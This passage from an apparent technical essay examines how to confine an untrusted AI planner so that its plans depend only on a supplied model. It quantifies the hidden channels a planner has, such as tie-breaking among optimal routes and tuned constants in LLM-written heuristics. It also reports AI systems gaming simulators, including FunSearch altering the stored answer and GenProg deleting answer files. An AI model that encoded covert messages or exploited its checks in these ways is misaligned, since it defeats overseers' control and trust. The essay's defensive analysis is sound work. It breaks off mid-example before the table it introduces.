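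People still have to read the definitions. In Traytel's version, an action may set the same fact to both true and false, in which case the fact ends up true, whereas the original paper rules out such actions. A planner that made the fact false instead would be working on a different model.

### From PDDL to the ground task

Engineers usually write PDDL rather than writing STRIPS by hand. PDDL describes actions with placeholders, such as "move from x to y if x and y are neighbours". A program called a grounder replaces the placeholders with actual objects. The small warehouse has six cells, so there are 36 ways to choose x and y, and 14 of them are legal moves.

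A grounding fault can go undetected by both the validator and the certificate check. Suppose the grounder drops the move from A1 to A2. The route over the ramp is then optimal in the ground task, so the planner can issue a valid certificate that the minimum cost is 10. The validator checks the route against the original PDDL and accepts it because it is legal there. Both checks pass, even though the optimality claim is false in the model the engineers wrote.

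Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026) call this a trust gap in *Towards a Certifying Grounder* and show how to close it for a related language, first-order logic over a finite set of objects. Their grounder logs every rewriting step. For example, one step might replace a statement about all neighbouring cells with one statement for each neighbouring pair, and a later step might delete a statement that is always true. A separate checker applies the logged steps to the original text and confirms that the result matches the grounder's output character for character.

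The grounder finished 505 of 515 test problems within an hour and 8 gigabytes of memory. The checker verified 436 of these groundings, ran out of memory on 66 and ran out of time on 3. Checking usually took no more than two or three times as long as grounding. The proofs ranged from a few hundred lines to millions. The longest came from problems whose statements lacked conditions like "if x and y are neighbours", so the grounder had to write out every combination of objects.

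The system does not read PDDL, and its checker has not yet been formally proved correct, although it was kept small enough to make a proof feasible. Planning therefore still has no certified way to get from the engineers' text to the ground task. Until it does, running two independently written grounders and comparing their output is an easy partial safeguard.

A further translation sometimes follows. Many planners store the robot's position as one variable with six values instead of six yes-or-no facts. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) describes a translation from the single variable to the yes-or-no facts, with a machine-checked proof that solutions in one form correspond to solutions in the other. Both forms are already ground, so the proof doesn't cover the step from PDDL.

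### Verified checkers and verified planners

If the planner is not trusted, the checker must be trustworthy. VeriPB has a formally verified version, and *PBLean* (2026) brings pseudo-Boolean certificates to another proof assistant, Lean 4. A verified checker guarantees only that the constraints imply the conclusion. The program around it has to confirm that the constraints describe the original planning task, write a second copy of the invariant for the state after an action, and confirm that the three proofs end in the required lemmas. A bug that made this program accept constraints describing a different task would have the same effect as a faulty grounder.

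The alternative is to verify the planner itself. Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger (2026) did this in *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans* for a planner that combines A* with the hᵐᵃˣ heuristic. They point out that widely used planners may contain bugs and that published theorems about planning may be wrong. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* presents a verified planner that instead turns the task into a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver.

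A verified planner needs no certificate for each run, so it avoids the problem of huge proofs. But every change to the program needs a new proof, and fast planners rely on many intricate optimizations. Engineers can change a certifying planner freely, because a mistake only leads to a rejected certificate.

A verified planner's code is fixed and available for inspection, so an engineer can also prove confinement, meaning that the planner reads nothing except the model. The theorem that its plans are optimal doesn't show this, because the planner could still use outside information to choose between equally good plans.

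### Limits of scale

A checker needs time polynomial in the combined size of the model and the certificate, but the certificate can be exponentially larger than the model. Every expanded state adds a constraint with one term for each fact. A search that expands 100 million states in a model with 1,000 facts would write about 100 billion terms for those constraints alone. A better heuristic shortens the proof because it leaves fewer states to expand. A pattern database needs its goal and inductivity proofs only once, while hᵐᵃˣ needs new ones for every state it evaluates.

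Planners could make certificates smaller by leaving out the proofs of the three lemmas and keeping only the invariant, as the hardware competition does. The checker then has to find the proofs itself. Helmert and Schindler show that this problem is coNP-complete, so no checker can solve it quickly in every case unless P = NP. The competition's checks still finished in reasonable time. Helmert and Schindler also prove that any lower-bound certificate for planning translates into a hardware certificate of only polynomially greater size, so planners could use the hardware checkers.

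Some techniques can't yet be certified efficiently, including partial-order reduction, which skips redundant orders of independent actions. If two robots can each move without affecting the other, the planner considers only one of the two orders. Some legal actions then lead out of the set of explored states, so the planner can't use that set directly as its invariant. Helmert and Schindler suggest that features of the hardware certificates might help, but they leave the question open.

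These certificates also cover a narrow range of formats. STRIPS, as they use it, has a single known starting state, no chance events and whole-number costs. It can't directly express actions that take time and overlap. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends certificates to planning with time, but only to show that no plan exists, not that a plan is optimal. A designer who wants certificates today may have to leave details out of the model to fit the format, which adds to the harm that such omissions can cause.

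### One certificate for sixteen routes

The same 14 comparisons would confirm the six minimum costs in the small warehouse's certificate whether those costs came from A*, a neural network or an employee's timings of the real building. "No cheaper plan exists in this model" therefore follows from the model, however the planner arrived at it. Lower-bound certificates are also complete, meaning one exists for every true lower bound. An auditor can therefore check validity confinement for any planner that produces the certificate.

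The certificate doesn't show that the planner used only information from the supplied model. The program that checks optimality receives the model, the certificate and the plan's cost, but it doesn't need the plan itself. In the full warehouse, one certificate for a cost of 10 therefore covers all sixteen lowest-cost routes.

Even so, the certificate greatly reduces how much information a planner can encode in its choice of route. Without it, a validator accepts any legal route to the goal, including routes that contain loops. There are infinitely many of these, so a planner could encode a message of any length. With the certificate, the validator accepts only the sixteen optimal routes, so the choice can encode at most 4 bits, as in the earlier tie-breaking example.

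Designers can remove those 4 bits by changing the costs so that no two of the sixteen routes tie. Each route has ten moves, so they can number the directions alphabetically (down 0, left 1, right 2, up 3) and read each route as a ten-digit number in base 4. They multiply the original costs by 4¹⁰ and add this number to the route's total. The number is always below 4¹⁰, so it matters only when the original costs are equal. The lowest-cost route is now the alphabetically first of the sixteen, and an ordinary lower-bound certificate proves that no other route is optimal. The model's states must now include the number of moves made, from 0 to 10, which raises the number of states from 18 to 198.

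The certificate could still carry a message, for example in the order of its lines, so the checker should keep the certificate and pass on only the plan and the verdict.

This method works only when the planner can find an optimal plan. Many practical problems are too large for that, so planners stop at the first acceptable plan. A validator can then confirm only that the plan is legal. The heuristic that guides the search strongly affects which legal plan it finds first.

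## Learned heuristics and value functions as a way in for outside knowledge

The supplied model fixes the moves, costs and goal of a search, but not the heuristic. Engineers can write the heuristic as a formula, train a neural network on solved problems to compute it, or ask a language model to write a program for it. Game-playing programs similarly use a learned value function to estimate how well things will go from a state. If the training data come from real buildings, the estimates may reflect facts about those buildings that the supplied model leaves out.

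How much learned estimates matter depends on the search algorithm. A* with an admissible heuristic always returns an optimal plan, so the estimates can affect only which optimal plan it returns. In greedy best-first search, they affect which valid plan the search returns and how good it is. In Monte Carlo tree search, they also affect which parts of the model the search explores at all.

### One optimal route among 184,756

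On an open floor of 11 by 11 cells where every move costs 1, a robot has to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. Every shortest route consists of ten moves right and ten moves down in some order, so there are 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 of them. Since log₂ 184,756 is about 17.5, the choice of route can encode up to about 17.5 bits while the plan stays optimal.

A heuristic can use this whole range. Suppose somebody picks one of the shortest routes in advance and defines the heuristic as the number of moves from a cell to the nearest cell on that route. This heuristic is admissible because the goal is on the route, so reaching the goal takes at least as many moves as reaching the route. The route's cell i moves from the start has a cost so far of i and an estimate of 0, for a sum of i. Any other cell i moves from the start has an estimate of at least 1, so its sum is at least i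 + 1. A* therefore expands the route's cell before any other cell at the same distance from the start, and reaches the next cell on the route from there. If A* keeps the first of several equally good ways into a cell, it returns the chosen route, and a certificate of optimality would be valid.

The 17.5 bits are an upper limit, and a heuristic trained on randomly generated grids may use none of them to describe the real world. A frozen network that receives only the model could reveal facts from its training data, but not where the supervisor is standing today. The limit applies to each plan separately, so plans for a hundred different grids of this size could together carry up to 1,750 bits.

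### Greedy search and longer plans

Greedy best-first search expands the state with the lowest estimate and ignores the cost so far. In the six-cell warehouse, a heuristic that counts the moves to the goal gives 1 for the ramp and 3 for the cell above the start. Greedy search therefore takes the ramp, at a total cost of 10. If a learned heuristic rates the ramp at 4 instead, the search goes round it and finds the route that costs 4. A validator accepts both plans, although they differ only because one estimate changed.

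Accepting longer plans widens the channel quickly. Suppose the open floor extends well beyond the start and the goal, and the robot may make up to 22 moves instead of 20. It then has 15,704,260 valid plans, including those that step back and forth, which raises the ceiling from 17.5 bits to 23.9.

In *Counting and Reasoning with Plans*, Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025) counted valid plans for benchmark tasks from planning competitions between 1998 and 2023. They started from the best known plan length for each task and then allowed longer plans. The table converts their counts into bits.

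| Longest plan allowed, relative to best known | Plans for the median task | Plans for the task with the most |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 times | over 10² (7 bits) | over 10¹⁵ (50 bits) |
| 1.1 times | over 10⁴ (13 bits) | over 10¹⁵ (50 bits) |
| 1.3 times | over 10⁵ (17 bits) | over 10¹⁸ (60 bits) |
| 1.5 times | over 10⁶ (20 bits) | over 10²¹ (70 bits) |

The programs could finish counting plans for fewer tasks as the limit rose. The tasks that dropped out probably had the most plans, so the table may well understate the growth.

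Cutting a search short has a similar effect. If the planner returns the best plan it has found so far, that plan may not be optimal, so the channel again includes longer plans. If it returns nothing, the failure can itself carry information, because a heuristic can influence which tasks fail. For example, its estimates on some tasks may be so poor that the search reaches its state limit.

### Monte Carlo tree search

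AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, builds a partial tree of future positions. A neural network gives it two things for each position: a value, which estimates the eventual result, and a prior, which assigns each move a probability of being worth exploring. The program then runs many simulations, each of which adds a position to the tree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, divides a simulation into four phases:

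- Selection: starting from the current position, follow the highest-scoring move at each step until the path leaves the tree.
- Expansion: add the new position to the tree.
- Evaluation: ask the network for the value of the new position.
- Backup: update the averages for all moves on the path with that value.

After the last simulation, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

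The score in the selection phase comes from a rule called PUCT, which *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) credits to Rosin's work of 2011 and later refinements by AlphaZero's developers. In position s, the search selects the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average value of the simulations that have tried move a from s, P(s, a) is the move's prior, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum runs over all moves b from s. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, a bonus for moves with a high network prior that the search has seldom tried.

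Suppose a robot's planner uses this rule at a junction that the search has visited 100 times. Values range from 0 to 1, an untried move has a Q of 0, and c is 1.25.

| Move | Prior P | Times tried N | Average value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.70 | 80 | 0.55 | 1.25 × 0.70 × 10 / 81 = 0.108 | 0.658 |
| Right | 0.29 | 20 | 0.50 | 1.25 × 0.29 × 10 / 21 = 0.173 | 0.673 |
| Down | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 × 0.01 × 10 / 1 = 0.125 | 0.125 |

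The search selects "right". Although "up" has the better average so far, the search has already tried it 80 times, so its bonus is smaller.

The search has not tried "down" and may never try it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that runs 800 simulations per move in board games. Its c starts at 1.25 and rises only to about 1.29 after 800 visits to a position. "Down" would then have a score of about 0.36, still far below 0.55, the average for "up". If the best route begins with "down", the planner will miss it. If the priors for "right" and "down" were swapped, "down" would have a bonus of 3.625 and the search would try it at once. The version in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* makes neglect even more likely because it counts an untried move as a loss, the worst possible value.

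AlphaZero's network cannot introduce an illegal move, because the program takes the legal moves, their results and the end of the game from the rules. MuZero replaces all of these with a learned model, so its search tree does not follow a supplied one. For an AlphaZero-style planner, an auditor can replay the log, confirm that every position follows from the model and recompute every score. The auditor can then see how the planner used the network's numbers, but not what those numbers are based on. In theory, Monte Carlo tree search converges on the best move and the network's influence fades as the number of simulations grows without limit, but neither is guaranteed after 800 simulations.

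### Heuristics that language models write

People can read a heuristic written as a short program, but not the weights of a trained network. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write such programs in Python. For each domain (a family of similar tasks, such as stacking blocks), the prompt contained the PDDL description, two example tasks, heuristics for two other domains and a list of common mistakes. The model wrote 25 candidates, and the researchers kept the one that solved the most training tasks with greedy best-first search.

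They tested the chosen heuristics on 720 tasks from eight domains of a 2023 planning competition. These tasks were much larger than the training tasks, with up to 488 blocks to stack instead of 29. Heuristics written by the model DeepSeek R1 solved 373 tasks. FF, a standard heuristic that ignores the facts an action makes false, solved 243 in the same planner and 295 in Fast Downward, a much faster planner. The best of the six standard heuristics they ran in Fast Downward solved 324.

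The search applies only the model's own actions, so every plan was valid, but the heuristics changed which plans it found. In Miconic, a domain about a lift carrying passengers, the search found several plans of up to 1,500 steps with DeepSeek R1's heuristic, but none longer than 800 with FF. In Blocksworld, the plans found with DeepSeek R1's heuristic were consistently shorter than those found with FF.

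Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2026), in *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, applied the idea to tasks with numerical quantities, such as fuel or money. They described the tasks in the programming language Rust, and a language model wrote the heuristics in Rust too. On 360 tasks from 18 competition domains, the system solved 247 when it could try up to ten of GPT-4.1's heuristics within ten minutes, and 207 when it used only the first one that compiled. The best single standard heuristic solved 217. A combination of six standard heuristics solved 295, although its designers had chosen the six using the same tasks.

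In Tuisov and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4.1 received only the rules of the domain. When it also received the particular task, the number of solved tasks fell from 247 to 225. This matters for confinement because developers can have the heuristic written before they give the planner any details of today's warehouse, apparently without losing performance. Tuisov and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 was too weak to use the extra information, so the result may differ for stronger models. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) uses language models to develop heuristics that should work in any domain, so a model can write one without being told that the tasks involve warehouses.

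### What a reviewer can see in the code

Corrêa and colleagues print DeepSeek R1's heuristic, about 130 lines of code, for Spanner, a domain in which a worker walks down a corridor, picks up spanners and tightens nuts at the far end. A reviewer can confirm that the code reads only the state and the map, opens no files and checks no clock. This is good evidence that nothing happening outside the supplied model during the run affects the heuristic's estimates.

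The reviewer will also notice that the program looks for a worker named "bob", because the example tasks used that name. If an engineer renames the worker, the heuristic returns infinity for every state. The heuristic also finds nuts and spanners by looking for those words in the objects' names, which makes the planner sensitive to labels that have no effect on the rules.

Names also affect how well a language model writes a heuristic. GPT-4.1's heuristics solved only one of 20 tasks in the Pathways domain and three of 20 in Settlers. Tuisov and colleagues think uninformative variable names and obscure goals are the likely reason. If so, the language model normally relies on what the names mean in the wider world.

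Code can be readable without showing why its numbers were chosen. Tuisov and colleagues print a heuristic for Pacman, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. It adds 10 for each remaining pellet and up to 150 for a nearby ghost, and subtracts 30 when an item that protects against ghosts is close enough to help. According to a comment in the code, these weights could be tuned, and the researchers describe such coefficients as guesses. A reviewer would have no reason to object to 47 or 53 instead of 50, so the exact value could encode something unrelated to the game without looking odd.

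Developers' choices also add information about the training tasks. Picking the best of 25 candidates can add up to log₂ 25, or about 4.6, bits.

The prompt to the language model may even include a request for tie-breaking preferences. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) studied planners that break large tasks into smaller ones. They prompted the model to add penalties that separate equally promising states, and suggested multiplying them by 0.001 where admissibility matters. If all costs are whole numbers and the penalties add up to less than 1, A* still returns an optimal plan, because any worse plan costs at least 1 more. The penalties then influence only which optimal plan it returns. They serve the innocent purpose of keeping the search from exploring many equivalent states, but they also let the language model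 directly influence that choice.

### LeanPlan: heuristics with proofs

The heuristics of Corrêa and colleagues can overestimate, so they don't guarantee an optimal plan. Testing can't provide that guarantee, because an admissible heuristic must never overestimate in any state of any task. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had a language model write each heuristic together with a proof that it is admissible. Both are in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant, so the proof is about the code the planner runs.

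A program first translates a PDDL domain into a Lean module, which fixes the vocabulary for the heuristic and its proof. In a warehouse domain, that vocabulary would include cells and moves but not supervisors. The module doesn't restrict the calculations, though, so a heuristic may still contain any constants the language model generates.

A coding agent, in this case OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then writes the heuristic and has to prove two properties for all states that the planner can reach:

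- Goal awareness: h(s) = 0 for every goal state s.
- Consistency: h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′) whenever action a, with cost c(a), leads from s to s′.

Admissibility follows from these. Consider any plan a₁, …, aₙ that passes through the states s₀, …, sₙ. Applying consistency to each action in turn gives

h(s₀) ≤ c(a₁) + h(s₁) ≤ c(a₁) + c(a₂) + h(s₂) ≤ … ≤ c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ) + h(sₙ).

The plan ends in a goal state, so the last term is 0 and h(s₀) is at most the cost of the plan. This holds for every plan, including an optimal one. Pereira and colleagues proved this step for all domains, so the agent only has to prove the two properties.

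For example, the agent produced the heuristic 2|W| + |R| + |F| for Miconic, where W is the set of passengers waiting for the lift, R is the set of passengers riding in it, and F is the set of floors, excluding the lift's current one, where it still has to pick up or drop off a passenger. Each waiting passenger needs two actions, boarding and leaving, while each riding passenger only has to leave. In one of the benchmark tasks, the lift is on floor 1 and has to take a passenger from floor 2 to floor 3.

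| Situation | Waiting | Riding | Floors still needed | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift on floor 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 and 3 | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 |
| Lift moves to floor 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 |
| Passenger boards | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Lift moves to floor 3 | 0 | 1 | none | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Passenger leaves | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

The estimate is exact here. In general, a move can remove at most one floor from F. Boarding or leaving lowers the passenger part of the sum by one and removes no floor from F, because it happens on the current floor. So no action lowers the estimate by more than its cost of 1, as consistency requires.

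The proof may rely on assumptions about the tasks, such as that no passenger waits on two floors at once. The agent has to write these assumptions as checks. LeanPlan runs the checks before each search and does not use the heuristic on a task that fails them. Three of 1,170 test tasks failed, all in one domain.

Pereira and colleagues use a separate program, the controller, to check whether the agent has succeeded, rather than relying on the agent's own report. The controller rejects any submission that adds a new axiom or contains a Lean command that skips a proof or trusts unverified code. It rebuilds everything from the source files, has Lean check the proofs and confirms that the heuristic accepts every training task. Finally, it checks that LeanPlan solves at least as many training tasks as Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, and expands fewer states in total on the tasks that both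 solve. This comparison matters because a heuristic that always returns 0 is easy to prove admissible but useless.

The agent succeeded in all 13 domains, taking an average of about 70 minutes and costing about $17 for each. On 900 test tasks from ten competition domains, LeanPlan solved 281 and Scorpion 221. Much of the lead came from Spanner, where LeanPlan's heuristic detects when too few spanners are within reach. Without Spanner, LeanPlan solved 209 tasks and Scorpion 191, and Scorpion did better in four of the ten domains. The team also invented three domains that couldn't have appeared in the language model's public training data. LeanPlan solved 67 of the 270 tasks in these domains and Scorpion 51. The agent therefore didn't need to have seen a domain before, although it could still draw on general knowledge about puzzles and programming.

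Users still have to trust some unproved parts, namely Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime, and LeanPlan's PDDL parser and formal definition of what PDDL means. If the planner finds no plan, that doesn't prove none exists. The method also covers only a simple form of PDDL in which every action costs 1.

### What an admissibility proof leaves open

LeanPlan proves that each plan it returns is optimal but does not prove that the supplied model alone determined the choice. When several states have the same f-value, its A* search expands the one with the lowest heuristic estimate first, so the language model's heuristic helps select among optimal plans.

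The two properties can't prevent this. The open-floor heuristic, the distance to a preselected route, has both, since it is 0 at the goal and changes by at most 1 with each move. It would probably fail the controller's speed test, because A* would expand nearly all of the 121 cells before finishing.

A more efficient heuristic can still steer the search. One example is the exact distance to the goal, minus 1 in every cell from which a shortest route can still pass through some chosen cell. This heuristic is also goal-aware and consistent, and with LeanPlan's tie-breaking the plan goes through the chosen cell. If that cell is in the middle of the floor, A* expands only about 45 cells. With 119 cells to choose from, such a heuristic can encode almost 7 bits. Nothing indicates that LeanPlan's actual heuristics contain such a preference, but the proofs don't rule it out.

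### Fixing the choice in advance

The cleanest remedy is a rule that leaves only one acceptable plan, such as the alphabetically first optimal one. The previous section enforced this rule by slightly changing the costs. LeanPlan requires every action to cost 1, so it needs a different method.

Suppose LeanPlan has found that the shortest route across the open floor takes 20 moves. A small program outside the planner then tries the moves in alphabetical order. It first applies "down" in the model and runs LeanPlan again from the new cell. If the shortest route from there takes 19 moves, the program keeps "down" because it can start an optimal route. Otherwise it tries the next direction. Repeating this until the program reaches the goal takes at most 4 × 20 = 80 further searches.

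The program uses only the proven costs and discards the routes that LeanPlan proposes. For this floor, it returns ten moves down followed by ten moves right if all the searches finish in time, and no plan otherwise. The heuristic can now affect only which of these two outcomes occurs, so it can pass at most one bit of information into the answer, provided that the answer is released at a set time.

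The main drawback is that the planner must solve the task optimally. In two studies by the same group of researchers, LeanPlan solved 227 of 720 tasks on the eight domains that both studies used, while greedy search with DeepSeek R1's heuristics solved 373. This gives only a rough idea of the loss, because LeanPlan had five minutes per task and the greedy planner had 30.

Accepting a longer plan doesn't avoid the problem. "The alphabetically first plan of at most 22 moves" is just as definite, but proving that no alphabetically earlier plan works again requires an exhaustive search.

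Always taking the alphabetically first route also has practical drawbacks, since that route may be the worst one for reasons outside the model. For example, it may run along a wall where people often stand.

### Choosing at random

A random choice among all optimal plans also satisfies information confinement, because the probability of each plan depends only on the model. It spreads the robot's traffic over many routes, but auditors can't reproduce a run unless the system records its random numbers. Those numbers also have to come from a source that the planner can't influence.

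The random choice has to be made after the search, from the full set of acceptable plans. Making A* choose randomly between states with equal sums isn't enough, because the heuristic that measures the distance to a preselected route produces that route without relying on ties.

Speck and colleagues built a tool that can do this without listing the plans one by one. It translates the task into a logical formula, then compiles the formula into a form that makes counting and uniform sampling easy. The compilation is the bottleneck, since counting plans is #P-complete and so probably even harder than finding one. With 30 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory per task, the tool counted the plans for 335 of 1,094 tasks at the best known length, and for 170 when it allowed plans 1.5 times as long.

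Random choice also works poorly when plans need not be optimal. In the earlier example, only 184,756 of the 15,704,260 plans with at most 22 moves are shortest routes, so a uniform draw would send the robot on a longer route than necessary almost 99% of the time.

### Releasing a single bit

The most restrictive design is a provability oracle. People write a formal statement, and an untrusted AI system looks for a proof. A small checker then releases one bit, which is 1 if it has received a valid proof and 0 otherwise. Nobody sees the proof. The checker releases the bit at a fixed time so that the timing carries no message.

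In planning, the statement might be "a fleet of six vans can make all of today's deliveries by noon". Any valid plan proves it, so the AI system doesn't have to find the best plan and may use any method, such as greedy search or a learned value function. This freedom is an advantage over the fixed rule on large problems. The system can't make the checker confirm a false statement, but it can withhold a proof it has found, so a 0 means only that the checker has received no valid proof.

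This makes the planner less useful, because the dispatcher learns that six vans are enough but not where to send them. That can help with decisions such as whether to hire a seventh van, but most users also want to know what each van should do.

People could obtain a route by asking more questions. On the open floor, they might ask whether a route of at most 20 moves begins with "right", then whether one begins with "right, right", and so on. But each withheld proof now changes the route, because people will try "down" if the system fails to prove that a shortest route begins with "right". By choosing which proofs to withhold, the system can steer them to any of the 184,756 shortest routes.

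To prevent this, the people asking the questions can require a proof for "no" as well as for "yes", using certificates like those in the previous section, and abandon the whole series if any proof is missing. The system can then only complete the plan that the questions determine or leave them without a plan. This is equivalent to the fixed rule and requires the same exhaustive search.

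## When the code that runs the model differs from the intended model

Every check so far compares the planner's work with rules that some program enforces, which may differ from the rules its designers intended. The designers' rules are the intended model. The rules that the running code enforces are the implemented model, which is the only one the planner works with.

A small programming error can make the code differ from the intended model. Suppose a programmer numbers the twenty cells of the full warehouse from 0 to 19, row by row from the bottom left. The start is cell 0, the goal at the other end of the bottom row is cell 4, and the cell above the start is cell 5. The code moves the robot left by subtracting 1 from its cell number, and checks only that the result is between 0 and 19 and isn't a shelf. Moving left from cell 5 therefore leads to the goal, on the opposite side of the warehouse.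 The planner returns "up, left" at a cost of 2 instead of 10, and the real robot drives into the wall when it follows this plan.

The planner used only the moves, costs and goal that the code supplied, so it stayed within the implemented model. An auditor who replays its log against the same code will find every step correct, and a planner that issues certificates could prove that no plan costs less than 2. The fault is easy to see in this short program, but a similar one would be harder to see in a physics or video game simulator, which contains far more code.

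### Errors in the rules

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many of them from the researchers involved. In some cases the system exploited a badly chosen reward, and in others it exploited the environment, which constrains an agent only in the ways somebody programmed. Most of the systems learned by trial and error, but an explicit search has the same weakness because it also selects whatever the code scores highest.

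In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders scored when all of them were out of sight, and the seekers scored otherwise. In early versions the playing field had no edge. The hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards for ever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the field and added a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

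The agents developed the kind of strategies the researchers wanted. Hiders built shelters from boxes, seekers used ramps to jump in, and hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the field. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million games the seekers had learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The code let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground, and an agent that gripped the box beneath it moved the box too. The team tracked how far boxes moved in each game, but this "box surfing" raised the figure only slightly, so the statistic alone would probably not have revealed it.

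*AI Finds A Way* describes another case, in which researchers were training agents to command small groups of soldiers in the video game StarCraft II. The rewards rose as if the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the soldiers running out of the area where the agents controlled them. Outside it, the game's built-in AI took over and fought fairly well. The researchers had intended each side to stay under the same control throughout, but the code let one side hand its soldiers to a better player. They fixed this by changing what happened at the area's boundary.

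A simulator that has worked well with weak planners may still contain such errors. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task was to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. A new agent was credited with success 40% of the time, an unprecedented rate, without leaving the first level. It ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters change their appearance at random. When a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle, the code counted the task as complete. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more thoroughly.

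### Numerical artifacts

Code can also follow the right rules and get the wrong result, because computers store numbers with limited precision and simulate time in steps. The collection *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes several such cases from evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter candidate solutions and keep the best.

In 1997 a researcher named Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design control software for a brake that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The software had to stop the aircraft without putting too much stress on the cable, the aircraft or the pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The solutions applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number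 rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress. On a real carrier, the same software would have tried to apply that force.

Another simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for soft robots made of fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, and the steps became so long that a robot's underside could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator corrected this by pushing the robot upwards, which added energy that the robot used to vibrate across the floor. The rule that solid objects push each other apart was correct, so a reviewer who compared the rules with the specification would have found nothing wrong.

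### Access to the machine

Some systems have altered the memory or files of the computer that runs the simulation. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write programs that solve mathematical problems, then runs the programs and scores the results. One of its developers told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch had found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. GenProg, an older program that repairs software using evolutionary search, produced a candidate that deleted the files containing the target answers. The scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score.

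In both cases the candidates were programs, so running them gave them access to the scoring system. A plan made of four direction words cannot gain that access as long as other software treats it only as data. Designers can reduce the risk further by running the checker on a separate machine and sending it only the list of moves.

A legal move can still crash the software that processes it. In a 1997 student competition, programs played five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One evolved player won many games by opening on an extremely distant square. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. Every move was valid under the intended rules, so a validity check would not have caught the problem.

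Of these faults, access to the machine is the most serious for confinement. A planner that exploits a wrong rule or a rounding error still learns nothing about the supervisor. But suppose the warehouse code is in C, which doesn't automatically check that a table index is in range, and the programmer forgets to check the cell number. "Left" from the start then leads to "cell −1", and the program reads the penalty from the memory just before the penalty table. If that memory holds a camera reading, the choice of route can depend on who is in front of the camera.

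*AI Finds A Way* also describes a similar case, in which Bird and Layzell evolved an electronic circuit on real hardware. They wanted it to generate a steady signal, but evolution produced a radio receiver that scored well by amplifying signals from nearby computers.

### When two models rank policies in opposite orders

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) offers a mathematical account of such failures. It considers two models with the same states, actions and rewards that may differ in what the actions do. Let J_T(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under model T, with later rewards discounted. The models T and T′ are exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

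J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

The two plans rank in opposite order under the two models. In the warehouse, "up, left" beats the ten-move route under the faulty code but never reaches the goal under the intended rules.

The paper compares an imperfect model with the real environment. Its definition works for any two models, so it also fits an intended model and an implemented one, but the paper does not apply it that way.

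One of its results concerns non-stationary policies, which may choose differently in the same state at different times. If two models don't order these policies identically, and neither model gives every policy the same value, then the models are exploitable. To see why, suppose π is better than π′ under T, but the two are equal under T′. Some third policy ρ must be better or worse than both under T′. If ρ is better, consider a mixture that chooses at the start to follow ρ with a tiny probability and π′ otherwise. This mixture is better than π under T′, but still worse than π under T because its value there is almost the same as that of π′. If ρ is worse, mixing a little of it into π has the same effect.

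The paper proves similar results for ordinary policies that depend only on the state, even if they are all nearly optimal or nearly deterministic, but these results don't cover finite sets of policies. A planner that chooses one fixed list of at most twenty moves has only finitely many options. A reversal therefore isn't inevitable, but the paper found no simple condition that would rule one out.

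A reversal may also be too small to matter. The paper therefore calls two models ε-exploitable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, it derives a safe horizon

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

Here δ measures how much probability the models assign to different next states, at the state and action where they disagree most. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If this horizon is no longer than H, the models are not ε-exploitable.

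For example, suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step it works, and γ is 0.9, so its effective horizon is 10. It has two policies, "always slow" and "always fast". In the intended model, the slow gear is safe, but the fast gear breaks the robot permanently with probability δ at each step. A programmer accidentally swaps the gears in the code. Always using the safe gear is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points, and always using the risky gear is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × (1 − δ)). The last column gives the safe horizon for a margin of 1 point.

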